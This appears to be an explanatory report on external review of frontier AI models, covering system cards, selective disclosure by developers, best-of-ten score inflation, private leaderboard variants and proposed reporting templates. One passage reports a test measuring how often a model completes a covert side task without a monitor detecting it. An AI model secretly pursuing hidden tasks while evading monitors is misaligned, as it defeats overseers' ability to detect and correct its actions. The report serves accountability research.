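# External Review of AI Systems: Selective Disclosure, Audits and Consistent Standards

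## Who tests AI systems and who decides what is published

In an external review, people outside the company that built an artificial intelligence (AI) system examine the system or the developer's claims about it. The developer usually tests the system first. It chooses the tests, runs most of them and writes the report, and outsiders work with whatever access the developer or the law gives them. Most of the current dispute is about frontier models, the general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, described in September how Anthropic and OpenAI were expanding their work with outside evaluators, amid doubts about the evaluators' methods and independence. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reported in December that six companies, including Anthropic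 and OpenAI, had agreed to hire external safety auditors by the end of the month.

### Accountability and transparency

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007), which is about the European Union, defines accountability as a relationship in which an actor must explain and justify its conduct to a forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens wanted a definition that an observer could check for, narrower than the common use of the word to mean openness or good conduct in general. *Accountability in artificial intelligence* (Novelli, Taddeo and Floridi, 2023) also lists standards among the features of accountability, and a forum needs a standard to judge conduct against. The relationship therefore has four parts: someone who answers, someone to whom they answer, a standard and a consequence. Algorithmic accountability is the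 same relationship applied to automated systems, where the people who build or use the system must answer for it.

Accountability requires more than transparency. When a developer publishes its test results, nobody in particular is responsible for reviewing them, and nobody can make the developer answer follow-up questions. Bovens also requires that the actor feel obliged to come forward, instead of being free to give whatever account it likes.

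For Bovens, the obligation may be informal or even self-imposed, as with voluntary audits, and bad publicity can count as a consequence. The forum does not have to impose the consequence itself. Many public audit offices, for example, can expose waste but must leave it to parliament to act. By that reasoning, an outside tester with no power to stop a release can still help hold a developer to account, provided someone who does have power acts on the findings. *A relationship and not a thing* (2022) adds the public as a third party alongside the actor and the forum, with courts often settling disputes over harm.

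### From uninvited audits to system cards

*Designing Accountable Systems* (2021) says the term "algorithmic accountability" first gained prominence through Nicholas Diakopoulos's work on how journalists might investigate algorithms that affect people's lives. Many reviewers in the 2010s similarly investigated systems without being invited to, using only the access any customer had. Some researchers searched résumé sites as a recruiter would and compared where men and women ranked, and others measured the error rates of commercial face-analysis software by sex and skin colour. In credit, however, a regulator could examine the lender's records. When customers complained in 2019 that the Apple Card gave women lower limits, New York's financial regulator examined the bank's lending data, and in 2021 it reported that it had found no unlawful discrimination.

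Also in 2019, Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed that developers publish such evidence themselves. In a "model card", a document of a page or two accompanying a trained model, the developer would state the model's intended uses, its test data and its performance, broken down by group where that mattered. The proposal built on the uninvited auditors' main finding, that a good average score can hide bad results for some people, and would make the developer responsible for reporting those results.

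OpenAI used the name "system card" for its documents on the image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022 and on GPT-4 in 2023. The broader name fits because these cards cover the safeguards around a model as well as the model itself. They have also grown longer, and a recent one from Anthropic runs to more than 200 pages, but developers still write them. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024) recounts a 2024 workshop where Rumman Chowdhury of the nonprofit Humane Intelligence described the standard practice as one where "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves".

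### One model, from training to release

Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1, from September 2026, is a good example because the company published a lot about it. Training produces many versions of a model, including "snapshots" taken along the way and a "helpful-only" version without safeguards. The finished model came in two configurations with identical weights (the numbers that training sets): Claude Fable 5.1 for general use, with extra safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, and Claude Mythos 5.1 for vetted customers, with looser ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) says the company decided which of the two to test "depending on context" and noted the choice each time. Both are useful, since Mythos shows what the model can do and Fable shows what most users will encounter. But the developer chooses which one to test, and readers can infer little about one configuration from the other's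 score.

Anthropic ran most of the tests of Mythos 5.1 in-house. It had to judge whether the model had crossed a threshold in the company's safety policy. The threshold would be met if the model could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI was dramatically speeding up AI progress. Anthropic had used automated research tasks for earlier models, but it did not run them this time because recent models had already beaten the best human scores on many of them.

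The remaining evidence is harder for outsiders to check. The most significant factor was the staff's experience of working with the model, but Anthropic quotes no specific examples in the card. The company also relied on internal measures of research speed, many of which it had redacted as sensitive from the public version of its August risk report. It published scores for CoBench, a test in which a model must find the root causes of problems that Anthropic's engineers had solved. But CoBench uses historical copies of the company's own code, logs and messages, so nobody can repeat it without Anthropic's help. The conclusion that the model had not crossed the threshold may well be right, but outsiders have to take a good part of it on trust.

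Test conditions can matter as much as the choice of test. On LinuxArena, Anthropic measured how often a model completed a covert side task without a monitor detecting it. Mythos 5.1 succeeded 22% of the time with its step-by-step reasoning switched off and 13.9% of the time with it on. Claude Mythos Preview, an older model, had reached 15% in both settings, though against an older monitor. Anthropic published both figures for Mythos 5.1, but a developer could make the new model look more or less stealthy than the old one by publishing only one of them.

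Developers invite outside testers to examine models before release. One such tester is METR, a nonprofit that studies how well AI systems can work on their own. METR (2026) reports that Anthropic gave it ten business days of access to Mythos 5.1 through an API (a way for programs to send prompts to the model), with the model's reasoning visible. METR ran a few tests but relied mainly on information from Anthropic: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. It also used background information on earlier models and another source it could not disclose.

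METR concluded that the model was likely unable to fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. In the card's opening summary, Anthropic accurately calls METR's findings consistent with its own assessment. But METR explained in a footnote that its work was not meant to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies, and someone who read only the summary could easily mistake it for such a check.

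The developer can also influence the wording. METR worked unpaid and wrote the first draft, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final text. That text included some of METR's doubts, among them the possibility that Anthropic had optimised training for tasks like the one on which the model did especially well. OpenAI's terms are stricter on paper. The contract excerpts that accompany OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) require testers to get written approval before publishing. They also class the contract's terms, and anything a tester produces by using an unreleased model, as OpenAI's confidential information. OpenAI says that it reviews publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy, and that payment never depends on the results.

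Developers also decide which outside testers to invite. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, had tested earlier Claude models, and Anthropic included the institute's hacking tests in its system card for Claude Opus 5. Anthropic declined to let the institute test Mythos 5.1 before its release, according to *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026), which drew on Financial Times reporting. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) called this the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release tests.

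Timing is the last thing to settle before publication, and it mattered for the next model, Claude Mythos 5.2. METR's summary (2026) gives observations from 23 September but was published on 9 November, the date of Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). In between, METR completed a broader assessment of AI research at Anthropic with much more internal information, and it refers readers to that assessment for its fuller view. There, METR calls the snapshot it had tested "Model 3 Early", so readers would struggle to connect the two documents without METR's note.

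After release, anyone with an account can test the public version. Some organisations maintain their own benchmarks, so that developers are not grading their own models. The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic* reports that the ARC Prize Foundation tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on unfamiliar problems and found that it beat the foundation's human baseline for efficiency on 96% of the levels. Checking a developer's own results is harder. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a review by researchers at a Norwegian institute, reports that outsiders cannot reproduce several of Anthropic's strongest benchmark results. Some headline figures depend on internal test software, large computing budgets or settings that the public API does not offer. The researchers found similar practices at OpenAI and Google.

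### The reviewers and what they can see

An evaluation is a particular test of what a system can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold. In an audit, which is broader, someone other than the developer examines a system, or a company's claims, against stated criteria. The same organisation may do both, as METR has.

| Reviewer | What it can normally see | Who decides on access |
|---|---|---|
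| Contracted evaluator | An unreleased model for days or weeks, plus documents that the developer selects | The developer, by contract |
| Auditor | Internal records, staff and systems, as far as the agreed scope reaches | The developer, unless a law requires the audit |
| Government institute | Unreleased models, sometimes with their reasoning and internal documents | Usually the developer, by voluntary agreement |
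| Regulator | Whatever the law entitles it to demand | The legislature and the courts |
| Independent researcher | The released product and public documents | The developer, through its terms of use |

Most outside work fits the bottom row. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, surveyed the field as of December 2025 and found that most evaluators had only the access of an ordinary user. Full auditing, which by their definition requires deep access to non-public information, did not yet exist. They did count METR's review of an Anthropic risk report among the first audits at the lowest of their four proposed assurance levels, which grade how much confidence a conclusion deserves.

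Privileged testers get more access, but only for a short time. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), OpenAI provided early versions of GPT-5 as well as the final candidates, and gave at least some testers access without safety filters. The longest continuous access any tester had was between two and three weeks. Brundage and colleagues cite pre-release tests in which the British institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found safety problems that developers then fixed.

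Independent researchers can publish without a developer's approval, but they may lose their access. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding third party AI research* reviewed the policies of seven major AI companies and found them inconsistent, opaque and burdensome. Researchers could wait for an unresponsive access programme to answer, or go ahead and risk having their accounts suspended.

Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) noted in July that nearly all safety testing rests on goodwill. The *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of frontier developers, similarly describes risk assessment as the work of internal teams, which outside assessors can complement "at the times and depths most likely to produce meaningful test signals". The developer also decides which times and depths those are.

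### The question and five answers to it

Many of these decisions are defensible individually, since tests can become outdated and some findings would help an attacker. But the same freedom allows selective disclosure, in which a developer publishes some results, conditions or findings and withholds others, so that the published part misleads. Can outside reviewers still hold AI systems to consistent standards?

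One proposal lets developers write their own reports but specifies what every report must contain, so readers can see what is missing. Brundage and colleagues propose giving independent auditors access to a company's confidential records and staff. Others want public authorities with the power to require tests, because developers can withdraw access from testers they invite. Many independent researchers want legal protection to test released systems and publish their findings without needing permission. Some critics expect audits to produce paperwork and reassurance without accountability, whoever conducts them.

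Much of the disagreement is factual. The camps differ on whether a reviewer can tell that the record is complete, whether two reviewers of the same system would reach the same result, whether reviewers can stay independent of the companies they examine, and whether an unfavorable finding has any consequences.

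## How selective disclosure distorts what outsiders know

A system card can mislead even when every number in it is correct, because readers also draw conclusions from what it leaves out. Developers can omit information in six main ways, and each tends to lead readers to a different mistake.

| What the developer does | What a reader may wrongly conclude |
|---|---|
| Skips a test without saying so | The developer checked and found nothing worth reporting |
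| Runs a test but keeps the result private | Nobody has the answer yet |
| Publishes the best of several attempts | The model usually scores this well |
| Tests one version and releases another | The results describe the model people are using |
| Publishes after launch | Early users had the evidence when they chose the model |
| Softens a finding in the summary | The details are as reassuring as the opening page |

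A developer that skips a test does not mislead readers if its system card says so. If the card says nothing, readers cannot tell whether nobody ran the test or the developer ran it and kept the result private. The difference matters a lot, because a danger the test would reveal is unknown to everyone in the first case but known to the developer in the second. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological risks, describes the case of the drug Vioxx. Its maker, Merck, obscured worrying data for five years before the drug left the market, exposing many patients to serious cardiovascular risk.

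A developer's choice of which version to test can make a model look weaker or stronger than it is. McCaslin and colleagues point out that testing a model only with its safeguards on makes it look less dangerous than it will be once someone finds a way around them. On a leaderboard, the developer wants a high score and may enter a version tuned to please the voters. Meta did this in April 2025 with Llama 4 Maverick. The version that ranked near the top was an experimental one tuned for conversation, not the one people could download.

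Selective disclosure can mislead outsiders even when no one intends to deceive them. A team that tries ten versions of a model and publishes the best one's score may feel that it is simply reporting on the model it chose. The score will still tend to be too high, by an amount that can be calculated.

### The best of ten

Suppose a developer has ten equally able versions of a model. Each would answer 50% of questions correctly in the long run, and each takes a test of 400 questions. Luck moves the scores around, and the standard error measures the typical size of that movement:

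√(0.5 × 0.5 / 400) = 0.025, or 2.5 percentage points.

About two thirds of scores will therefore land between 47.5% and 52.5%. If the ten scores vary independently, the highest will average about 1.54 standard errors above the true score (the average maximum of ten random draws from a standard bell curve). That is 50 + 1.54 × 2.5, or about 54%. The developer publishes this highest score. It comes from a real test, but the winning version would average 50% if anyone retested it on new questions.

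The usual error margins do not solve the problem. A 95% interval around a single score should miss the true value 5% of the time, but an interval around the highest of ten scores misses it 22% of the time, almost always because the score is too high.

A reader who knew all this could subtract four points. The right amount to subtract depends on how many versions the developer tried, which readers can't tell from the score.

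| Versions tried | Average best score if every version's true score is 50% | True score at which the best would average 54% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 54.0% |
| 3 | 52.1% | 51.9% |
| 10 | 53.8% | 50.2% |
| 27 | 55.0% | 49.0% |
| 50 | 55.6% | 48.4% |

A published score of 54% fits every row of the last column, so it could come from a model that answers about 54% of the questions correctly or from one that answers fewer than half correctly.

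A reader who knew how many versions the developer tested still could not tell how much selection had inflated the published score. Versions of the same model tend to fail on the same questions, so their scores on the same test rise and fall together, and the developer gains less by choosing the best one. Ten versions that gave identical answers would offer no advantage. The versions may also differ in real ability. If their true scores varied with a standard deviation of 2.5 points, in addition to the variation from luck, the best score would average 55.4% and the winner's true score about 52.7%, so half of the winner's lead would be real. The developer can work this out from the full set of scores, or retest the winner on new questions and publish that result, but a reader who has only the best score can do neither.

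### Private attempts on a public leaderboard

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) found this kind of selection on Chatbot Arena, a very influential public ranking of AI models. Visitors to the site type in a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The published scores come from a statistical model that uses these votes to give each AI model a strength, π, such that model *i* beats model *j* with probability πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ). This method assumes that the votes are a fair sample of how each model performs, and choosing the best of several entries breaks that assumption.

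The researchers combined records of about two million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 developers. To find unreleased models, they also collected about 5,800 contests from the site between January and March 2025. They counted 27 private variants from Meta in the period leading up to Llama 4, and ten from Google. A separate leaderboard for vision models brought Meta's total to 43. The developers did not have to publish the scores of the variants they dropped. The researchers found no private variants from academic laboratories, and concluded that only some developers knew about the option.

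How much testing variants privately raised scores is disputed. Singh and colleagues simulated variants whose true strength varied around a common average and found that trying 20 of them raised the best score by about 50 points. Part of that gain would be real, since a larger batch is more likely to include a better model. A summary box in the same paper gives a gain of about 100 points for ten variants, which is inconsistent with that result. In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, the leaderboard's operator, LMArena, disputed the 100-point figure, objecting that the simulated gain depended on a spread of scores the researchers had picked arbitrarily. LMArena estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking to zero as new votes arrive.

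The paper's better evidence is a small experiment on the live site. The researchers entered two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a model made by the AI company Cohere. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. LMArena replied that the margins of error overlapped, so the gap was ordinary noise. That is correct, but a developer who keeps only the higher score exploits that noise. The margins were about 20 points each way, which implies a standard error of roughly 10. With errors of that size, the best of 27 identical copies would score about 20 points too high on average. LMArena's figure of 11 is compatible with this, since the errors shrink as votes accumulate.

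The researchers also entered two variants of a larger model, both strong final candidates by Cohere's internal measures. They scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. Some of that gap may reflect a real difference in quality. LMArena argues that it is good to help developers find their best model, and we agree as long as readers know how the developer found it.

LMArena also rejected the charge of favouritism. It said its policy had been public since March 2024, and that any developer could test as many variants as the site had room for. Cohere had tested nine. Several of the researchers had a competitive interest because they worked at Cohere, and they began the study after noticing that one of their own models seemed to appear less often than its rivals. They disclose this in the paper. LMArena promised some changes, including marking a released model's score as provisional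 until it had 2,000 new votes if its developer had tested more than ten models in parallel.

New votes correct the score of the model that the developer released, just as retesting the winner on new questions would. They do not reveal how the other variants scored, and the programmer Simon Willison complained that the operators' first public response left this out. He thought the hidden scores would have been a useful sign of how well the companies were building models, and that the policy encouraged them to game the ranking.

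Private entries also let a developer collect the questions that people ask. When Singh and colleagues went from one variant to three, the share of prompts they collected rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. To test how much such data might help, they trained versions of a model on different mixtures. The version trained without Arena data won 23.5% of comparisons against a fixed opponent on a related test. The win rate rose to 49.9% with 70% Arena data, but the score on a general knowledge test did not improve. LMArena objected that the related test uses 500 fixed prompts and an AI judge, so the result may not apply to the live site. Still, the experiment suggests that a developer could gain from repeated private testing even without luck.

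Few published scores get anything like the Arena's stream of new votes. In *EVALUATION CARDS*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) gathered about 102,000 results covering 5,816 models. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result, so readers had no other party's result to compare it with.

### What developers leave out at release

The Arena study concerns results that developers obtained and then dropped. The broadest evidence on tests that never appear at all comes from *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* by Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025). They examined what developers published with 186 model releases, along with 248 later sources, most of them by outsiders. Sixteen volunteers graded the detail on each of seven kinds of social impact from 0 to 3. A 0 meant no evaluation, a 1 a vague mention, a 2 concrete results with little about the method, and a 3 enough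 detail to understand the test properly. In a sample graded separately by two people, the marks matched exactly 85% of the time.

Sensitive content, such as hate speech, was the best-covered subject, but half of the release reports contained nothing on it. The share with nothing was 54% for financial costs, 59% for environmental impact, 65% for unequal performance across groups of people, 67% for bias and stereotypes, 83% for privacy, and 92% for the working conditions of the people who label data and moderate content. About two thirds of releases therefore lacked evidence on how a model treats different groups, which model cards were originally meant to provide.

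Developers' reports averaged 0.77 for detail, and outside evaluations averaged 2.64. The way the team collected its sources probably exaggerates that gap. The team searched for outside studies on these subjects, so every study it included addressed at least one of them, whereas a release report scored zero for each subject it ignored. The scores also measure how much a report discloses, so a report can score well while describing a bad test. The rates at which developers left subjects out are firmer evidence, because they describe the developers alone.

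Reporting has also become less detailed in some areas. The four models released in the third quarter of 2022 averaged 2.25 for reporting on environmental impact, and the eleven released in the third quarter of 2025 averaged 0.18. The average for bias fell from 1.5 to 0.32 by the second quarter of 2025, then recovered to 1.09 in the following quarter. Some quarters included so few models that no single average is strong evidence, but the researchers found similar declines within individual companies. Meta reported bias tests in detail for its early Llama models but mentioned them only vaguely for the latest one in the study.

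To find out why, the team interviewed ten people who develop or evaluate models, five of them at for-profit companies. One said that evaluations often happen only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". Another said the environment had become a touchy subject and companies did not want to look bad, "so they just don't report anything". Some also said that good tests do not exist for many of these subjects and that small organisations lack the staff to invent them. Ten people from the researchers' own professional networks cannot show how common each reason is, but the interviews suggest that some gaps have innocent explanations and others do not.

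Developers could have settled many of these cases by stating in their reports when they had not run a test, but Reuel and colleagues found no report that openly did so. When a report omits a test, the developer might have seen no need for it, had no good method, or disliked the result.

Developers published about 13% of the results they reported on their own models after release, often in more detail than the results they published at launch. OpenAI published fairness results for GPT-3.5 a year and a half after releasing the model. By then many people had already chosen it, and those still deciding may have cared more about a newer model.

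### Late and missing system cards

Sometimes a developer publishes the whole system card late. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 and promoted it as its most capable model, but published no card with it. On 2 April, a spokesperson said that Google had tested the model before release and that its documentation was "forthcoming" (Nolan and Kahn, 2025, *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*). Google still had not published a card a week later, but did so in mid-April.

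Google had promised more disclosure than this in July 2023, when it signed White House commitments that included publishing a report for every major public release more powerful than the current state of the art. It made similar promises under a G7 code of conduct later that year and at a summit in Seoul in 2024. Google also did not answer when the reporters asked whether the British or American government institute had tested the model, although it had given the British institute earlier versions of Gemini.

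Nolan and Kahn noted that OpenAI also published the system card for Deep Research, its tool for compiling long reports from the web, weeks after launch, and that critics found Meta's safety report on Llama 4 too short and lacking in detail. Google, OpenAI and Meta all eventually published something. The delays mattered most in the first weeks after launch, when customers and journalists were judging the models by the companies' own performance claims.

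In February 2026, Google upgraded Deep Think, a mode in which Gemini 3 works on difficult problems. The upgrade scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract puzzles, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's safety framework calls for new evaluations when an update materially improves performance. The Midas Project, a group that campaigns for AI companies to keep their commitments, asked whether Google had published any. According to Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, a spokesperson answered that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so that model's evaluations applied. When the group asked again, Google added that it had done more safety evaluations and that these had shown the upgrade to be fit for release.

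Google brought out Gemini 3.1 Pro the following week, along with a separate model card for it (Google DeepMind, *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, 2026). Google said the "upgraded core intelligence" behind the new model had first appeared in Deep Think the week before (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Gallagher infers that for seven days people were using a new frontier model while Google pointed to tests of the old one. The inference is reasonable, though "core intelligence" is vague and the two products may have differed in ways that mattered for safety. If it is right, Google tested one version and released another, published late, and kept its additional results private for that week. Google (2026) did publish notes on how it had run the upgrade's capability benchmarks, so it had time to document favorable results.

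The introduction to OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model from the same month, is an example of a reassuring summary. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model that OpenAI rated "High" for cybersecurity risk, and in the introduction OpenAI said that it was activating the safeguards associated with that rating. On page 29 it conceded that its measures might not appear to meet the standard in its own framework. The Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking California's AI safety law. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that the group had misread it. OpenAI reads the framework as requiring the extra safeguards only for a model that combines high cyber risk with the ability to work independently for long periods, and it did not believe that GPT-5.3-Codex had that ability.

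OpenAI may be right about what it meant, and it did disclose the problem on page 29. But Gallagher notes that OpenAI says it has no robust way to test for long-range autonomy, so its defence relied on a judgement that outsiders could not easily check. Someone who read only the introduction would not have known about the problem. Readers could also miss the most important qualification in METR's review of Mythos 5.1, because it was in a footnote.

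Gallagher also quotes Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original safety policy, on why findings might drift in this direction. The policy would have required a costly slowdown if a model crossed certain thresholds, and Karnofsky said this created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". He did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions as a result. Outsiders would struggle to judge whether he was right, because the people under pressure also write the summary.

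Frontier developers now rarely release a model without disclosing anything about it. *Model cards...collect ‘em all?* (Campsie, Hall and wisdom, 2026) found in September that most new frontier models come with some combination of benchmark results, safety evaluations and system cards. California law also requires the largest developers to publish a transparency report for each frontier model they release, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly.

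Elsewhere, developers often publish no safety results. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis counted 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and September 2026. Only 31 had a published safety result specific to that model, and only nine had one by launch. The researchers found no safety disclosure of any kind for 813. The companies may have run tests privately, so outsiders cannot tell from these figures how much testing took place.

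Even when a model has a card, the card may contain little useful safety information, so counting published cards can overstate how much developers disclose. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on the sharing site Hugging Face. All but two had a card, and about three quarters had fields about safety. But many of those fields contained little more than a warning that the model might produce harmful content, and didn't mention any test or the conditions under which the model fails.

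### When withholding is justified

Some secrecy protects people, because the questions in a biological weapons test, and a model's best answers to them, could help someone build a weapon. McCaslin and colleagues recommend that developers leave such details out of the public report, show them to an independent third party such as a government institute, and include that party's statement in the report. The risk can justify withholding the contents of a test and sometimes the exact results. It is much harder to see how an attacker would benefit from learning that the developer ran the test, which version of the model it tested or how many attempts it made.

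Developers sometimes publish results even on sensitive subjects. In November 2026 OpenAI released a classifier that detects images of child sexual abuse, along with a model card detailing its evaluation. Possessing such images is a crime in most countries, so outsiders could hardly assemble their own test set. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, called this a rare move in a field where platforms had relied on a few opaque classifiers. They argue that the figures help people use the system well and improve it. A detector's error rates are less dangerous to publish than instructions for a weapon, but the case undermines the idea that a dangerous subject alone justifies withholding results.

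Trade secrets are a legitimate concern too, since a full account of a test could reveal how a company trains its models. The Seoul commitments, which Google signed, let a company withhold details that would make harm more likely, or whose commercial sensitivity outweighs the public benefit of disclosure, as Nolan and Kahn report. But signatories also promised to share the more detailed information with their home governments. The exception can cover training methods, internal code and perhaps some scores on unreleased products. It does not easily cover the fact that a developer never tested for bias, which may embarrass the company and lose it customers but is not a trade secret.

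If a tester finds a way around a model's safeguards, the developer can reasonably wait to publish it until the problem is fixed, because publishing sooner would help attackers. The developer should also keep some test questions private permanently. Otherwise, a later model may learn the answers in training and the test will stop working. Neither reason applies to a whole system card. A developer can publish the rest of the card on time and state that it is holding one finding back until a fix is ready.

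Launch pressure explains many shortcomings in developers' reports but doesn't justify all of them. Developers write these reports on tight commercial schedules, with several internal teams and outside testers working in a hurry, and McCaslin and colleagues warn that this increases the risk of errors. A developer that needs another week to check a result should take it. But the developer also chooses the launch date, and could usually delay the launch until the report is ready. An urgent update that fixes a harmful fault might be an exception, though even then the developer could quickly write a short report listing the unfinished tests.

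Developers also have good reasons to try many versions and to skip some tests. Comparing candidates is a normal part of building a model. Singh and colleagues accept that private testing is useful because it lets people try models in development without knowing whose they are, but they want the leaderboard to limit the number of variants and publish every score. A small laboratory may have no reliable way to test for leaks of private data. These reasons don't justify hiding the number of attempts or the missing test, either of which a developer could disclose in a sentence.

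Softening a finding in the summary is the hardest form of selective disclosure to defend. If the developer has printed the full finding a few pages later, it cannot claim that danger, commercial secrecy or lack of time kept it from being equally frank in the summary. A summary does have to leave things out, and people can honestly disagree about which findings matter most.

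## The case for standard reports written by developers

Supporters of standard reports want to require developers to disclose skipped tests and repeated attempts. If every developer had to answer the same questions in the same form, readers could compare models and notice when an answer was missing. Developers would still run their own tests and write their own reports. They would not have to open their code, training methods or internal messages to an auditor, so this is probably the cheapest of the five remedies and the easiest for companies to accept.

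California's legislature took a similar view in 2025 when it passed SB 53, a law on frontier models. In findings that *OmniCompliance-100K* (2026) reproduces, the legislators acknowledged that major developers had voluntarily made safety frameworks an industry practice. But they thought some developers' reporting was too patchy to protect the public, and concluded that the state needed "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting".

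### Why silence does not give a developer away

In theory, developers would publish their test results without a law requiring it. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed that a seller with private evidence about its product may have to reveal it even when the evidence is bad. Suppose that developers' test scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, that customers know this, and that developers can hide their scores but cannot fake them. If every developer kept quiet, customers would assume a score of 50, so any developer with more than 50 would gain by publishing. Customers would then realise that the silent developers had scored below 50 and would assume 25, so a developer with a score of 40 would gain by publishing too. This process, which economists call unravelling, continues until every developer with a score above zero has published.

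The gaps in AI developers' release reports show that they don't behave like this. One explanation comes from the accounting scholar Ronald Dye, who showed in 1985 that unravelling stops early if customers cannot tell whether a silent seller has anything to hide.

Suppose that only some developers have run the test. Let *p* be the share that have a result, and *t* the score below which they hide it. The silent developers are then a mixture. A share 1 − *p* have no result and would score 50 on average. A share *p* × *t*/100 have a hidden result, and those results average *t*/2. Customers cannot separate the two groups, so they assume the average of the mixture. A developer whose score is exactly *t* gains nothing by publishing or by hiding, which means that the assumed score must equal *t*:

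*t* = [50(1 − *p*) + (*pt*/100)(*t*/2)] / [(1 − *p*) + *pt*/100]

The solution is:

*t* = 100√(1 − *p*) / (1 + √(1 − *p*))

If half of the developers have a result, *t* is about 41. Out of 1,000 developers, 500 have nothing to report and 207 hide a score below 41, and the average for those 707 is about 41. A developer with a score of 30 does better by not reporting it, because customers then assume a score of 41. If nine in ten developers have a result, they hide scores below about 24.

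| Developers with a result | They hide scores below | Number hiding a result, per 1,000 developers | Silent developers who are hiding one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 41 | 207 | 29% |
| 75% | 33 | 250 | 50% |
| 90% | 24 | 216 | 68% |
| 99% | 9 | 90 | 90% |
| 100% | 0 | 0 | – |

A developer's silence becomes more suspicious as testing spreads, but slightly more developers hide a result when 90% have one than when 50% do. Those hiding a result can still be mistaken for the few that really have none.

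A standard can require each developer to list all the tests it has run, including those whose results it withholds. Customers who see a listed test without a score know that the developer is hiding one, and unravelling can start again. Rules about how to report the tests a developer picks do not have this effect, however detailed they are. The list would also need to include every version tested and every repeat, or a developer could still present the best of ten attempts as the only one.

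A developer might respond by skipping a test whose result it fears. In the example, customers would assume that an untested model scores 50, which is better than a bad result. So the standard also needs a core set of subjects on which each developer must either report a test or state that it ran none. The argument only works if customers notice the gaps and developers report their scores truthfully.

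### Four templates for a report

Researchers have proposed several templates, and the four below differ a lot in what they cover. STREAM, from McCaslin and colleagues, is the most demanding. It has 28 criteria for reporting a chemical or biological benchmark, and a report earns one point, half a point or nothing on each. Only information in the report itself counts, even if the benchmark's designers have published the same details elsewhere. McCaslin and colleagues consider a report sufficient for independent scrutiny only if it fully meets every applicable criterion.

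*EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) proposes a much shorter form that lists a model's capability and safety scores together. The similarly named Evaluation Cards, from Reuel and colleagues, are instead pages on a public website that software fills in from results developers and others have already published. The website is based on a longer checklist that the researchers compiled from 52 papers on evaluation. The last template, *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025), covers the circumstances of a test, such as who carried it out and what access they had.

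| Information | STREAM | EvalCards | Evaluation Cards | Audit Cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject of the report | Each chemical or biological benchmark in a model report | A model's capability and safety scores | Published scores from many sources | One audit or evaluation |
| Model tested | Exact version, and how it differs from the released one | Name of the model | Name or version, as the source gives it | Scope of the system examined |
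| Prompts, tools and settings | In detail, with limits on time and computing | Prompting method for each score | A few basic settings, with more for agents | General description; details left to other standards |
| Margin of error | Required, with the number of runs | No field | Optional | Left to other standards |
| Human comparison | Required, or a reason for leaving it out | No field | On the checklist | Left to other standards |
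| Testers | Graders' qualifications and affiliations | Name of any outside assessor | Developer or outsider | Expertise, background, selection and pay |
| Sensitive details | An outsider sees them and vouches for them | No field | Disclosure policy, on the checklist | Redaction |
| Disputes | Notable disagreements about the results | A form, a responsible team and a timetable | Correction route, on the checklist | Contact details and a correction route |
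| Tests run but not reported | No full list | No field | Two questions on the checklist | No field |

The last row matters most by Dye's reasoning, and all four are weakest there. STREAM comes close in two places. For each benchmark in the report, developers must say whether they also tried major variations, such as different safeguards or tools, and give the results. They must also describe any other important evidence behind their conclusions. In one sample answer, a fictional developer mentions assessments of 12 threat scenarios that it could not report in detail for safety reasons. But the developer decides which evidence is important and can leave out a whole benchmark.

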